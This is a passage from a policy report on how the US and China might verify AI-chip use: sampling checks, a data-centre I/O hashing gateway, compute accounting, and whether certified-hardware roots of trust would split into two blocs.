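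*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes another low-tech check, in which an authority would ask a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had smuggled them elsewhere would struggle to produce them. The check does not depend on a signed message from the chip, but it is fairly intrusive.

Outside devices can reveal more about what the chips are doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. It works roughly like this:

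1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden signal, such as unused fields, and evens out the timing.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspecting country.
3. The inspecting country later picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the original data in a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes and fits the work that the operator declared.

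The gateway needs random numbers for the first step, and neither country should be able to choose them. To produce them, each country's device commits to a secret number before seeing the other's. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them with XOR.

The two countries don't need a processor that both trust if they use optical splitters to monitor each other's equipment. A splitter is a simple piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, so both sides receive the same signal and neither can alter the other's copy. The operator can then confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator has not changed them.

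The inspecting country can check a random sample instead of everything. The formula for sampling chips also applies to data. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Its main limitation is that it would not prevent a forbidden run inside the data centre. It would only make the results harder to get out, and only if inspectors make sure there is no hidden cable or radio. An operator might also hide data in the AI's ordinary answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues considered, an operator could get a large AI model out of the building this way in less than three days.

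The third alternative is to rerun some of the declared work and check whether the results match. This supports what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, at most 200,000 remain for secret work. The inspectors can then judge whether that would be enough to break the agreement.

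The re-run must happen somewhere that won't leak either side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Securing such a site is still a smaller problem than trusting every AI chip in the world, because two countries could jointly guard one building containing a modest number of chips.

The neutral data centre would probably need both countries' chips, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. A program that ran on Huawei chips may not give exactly the same results on Nvidia's. Cankaya and colleagues note that a computation can already be repeated exactly when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They suggest either using chips identical to the operator's while controlling everything that enters and leaves, or imitating the operator's chips in software. A country could then check work on foreign chips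 without trusting their maker.

None of these methods covers chips that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. Some of the rest belong to known smaller owners or are in China, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller centres.

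Whether a national split in certified hardware matters depends on the rule being checked. Training a leading AI model takes many chips, while running a finished one takes relatively few. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore warns that some checks would give confidence only if they covered virtually all relevant chips.

### The case that it would split

China already has most of what a separate system needs: its own algorithms, security chips, certificate issuers, approved-product list and AI chips. It also has experience with hardware that blocks unapproved software. Joining a foreign system would mean giving up some control over this technology, whereas government buyers have spent years moving toward more domestic control.

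The market is separating too. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China built up its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China buys fewer American AI chips, it has less need for its own computers to accept American certificates. Bessent had a political interest in saying so, however, and Nvidia's sales figures show that China is still buying.

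American policy adds to China's suspicion. A Chinese official could easily see a proposal for global certified hardware as another way to enforce American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally view American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when the two governments discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation described American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

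Talks resumed in 2026, but on subjects that require much less trust:

- **September, New York.** The two sides discussed AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.
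- **September, Washington.** During Xi Jinping's state visit, the countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
- **November, before the Shenzhen summit.** Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet.
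- **November, Shenzhen.** Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this.

An incident hotline doesn't need certified chips, and the two countries announced no way to check the military promise. Keeping chip controls out of the AI talks probably made the talks easier to start, but it also left out the subject a joint hardware system would depend on.

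Some people in China also worry about a split. According to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing, said that American export controls and investment reviews could raise costs and fragment supply chains. But Chen was talking about trade and did not propose a shared way to certify chips.

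### The case that it would not

A certified-hardware regime meant to limit dangerous AI would give China little reassurance if it covered only Chinese chips, because China would also want to know what American companies were doing. The United States would likewise want to know what Chinese companies were doing. Both countries therefore have a reason to seek some connection between their systems. They never had that reason with wireless networks, because WAPI, like a national security chip, could serve China's aims at home even if no other country used it.

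China and the United States also share at least some of the fear behind the proposals. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Aarne and Petrie think states would agree more easily on preventing a loss of control than on disputed goals such as limiting misinformation. A serious accident could make cooperation more attractive, as Baker and colleagues argue the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons.

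The technical obstacles are smaller than they may seem, because one device can support both countries' algorithms. A design with two processors is also manageable while there are only two main blocs, but it would become much more awkward if five or six countries each insisted on their own processor.

The case for a split is stronger at present. A shared fear gives rival governments a reason to want verification, but it does not make either willing to put the other's processors in its most important data centres. Inspectors and outside devices could also reassure them, with far less risk of a remote shutdown.

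### One root, two recognised roots or two closed systems

A split could take more than one form, and the differences would matter a great deal in a crisis.

| | One shared root | Two roots that recognise each other | Two closed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies a chip | A joint body | The bloc that made it | The bloc that made it |
| Does the other side accept the chip's reports? | Yes | Yes, while recognition lasts | No |
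| What the countries must agree on | Design, factories, keys and updates | Report formats and access to factories | Nothing about certificates |
| Who could stop a country's chips | Possibly the joint body, or a member with a veto | Its own bloc | Its own bloc |
| If relations collapse | A dispute over updates could stop chips everywhere | Each side stops accepting the other's reports | The hardware is unaffected |

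**One shared root** would be the simplest system to use. Every chip's certificate would lead back to the same key, so any country could check any chip. A joint body could divide the key so that signing a certificate required both China and the United States. Each would then have a veto over new certificates, which is tolerable if existing chips keep working. But if every chip needs a signed update every three months, either country could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. As a fallback, Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules guaranteeing users certain rights. This could limit the damage from a political deadlock, but it would not stop a manufacturer from using a trigger it had hidden in the hardware.

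**Two roots that recognise each other** would leave each government in charge of its own chips. If the United States withdrew its recognition, China's data centres would keep running, and China would lose only a way to reassure the Americans. This makes the arrangement much easier for both governments to accept. But recognition alone would not stop a government from vouching for something false. Each side would want its inspectors in the other's factories and would still need independent checks on the data centres.

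Two closed systems are the most likely outcome if nothing changes, because they require no agreement between China and the United States. They would be good enough for each country's domestic rules, but they would be the worst outcome for companies in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which might have to buy different chips for Chinese and American customers, or chips with both countries' certificates.

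An AI agreement would still be possible if China and the United States used closed, incompatible AI chips. The United States and the Soviet Union checked many of their arms-control promises with their own satellites, and later with inspectors, without sharing the electronics in their missiles. China and the United States could likewise check each other's data centres without relying on the chips themselves. This would probably be more intrusive than exchanging signed reports, because inspectors would need access to the buildings.

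The second outcome is the most realistic form of shared certification. A single root of trust for whole AI chips is the least likely of the three outcomes, but the countries might share a smaller part, such as an enclosure or a gateway, that neither could use to switch off the other's computers.

Early choices could make it harder for countries to recognize each other's certificates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks on exported chips would be a useful trial for later international agreements. These checks would test the technology, but they would also establish a system in which American companies hold the keys and the buyers under suspicion are mainly Chinese. A small reciprocal trial, in which the United States and China each checked a few of the other's chips, would better test whether they could accept each other's certificates.
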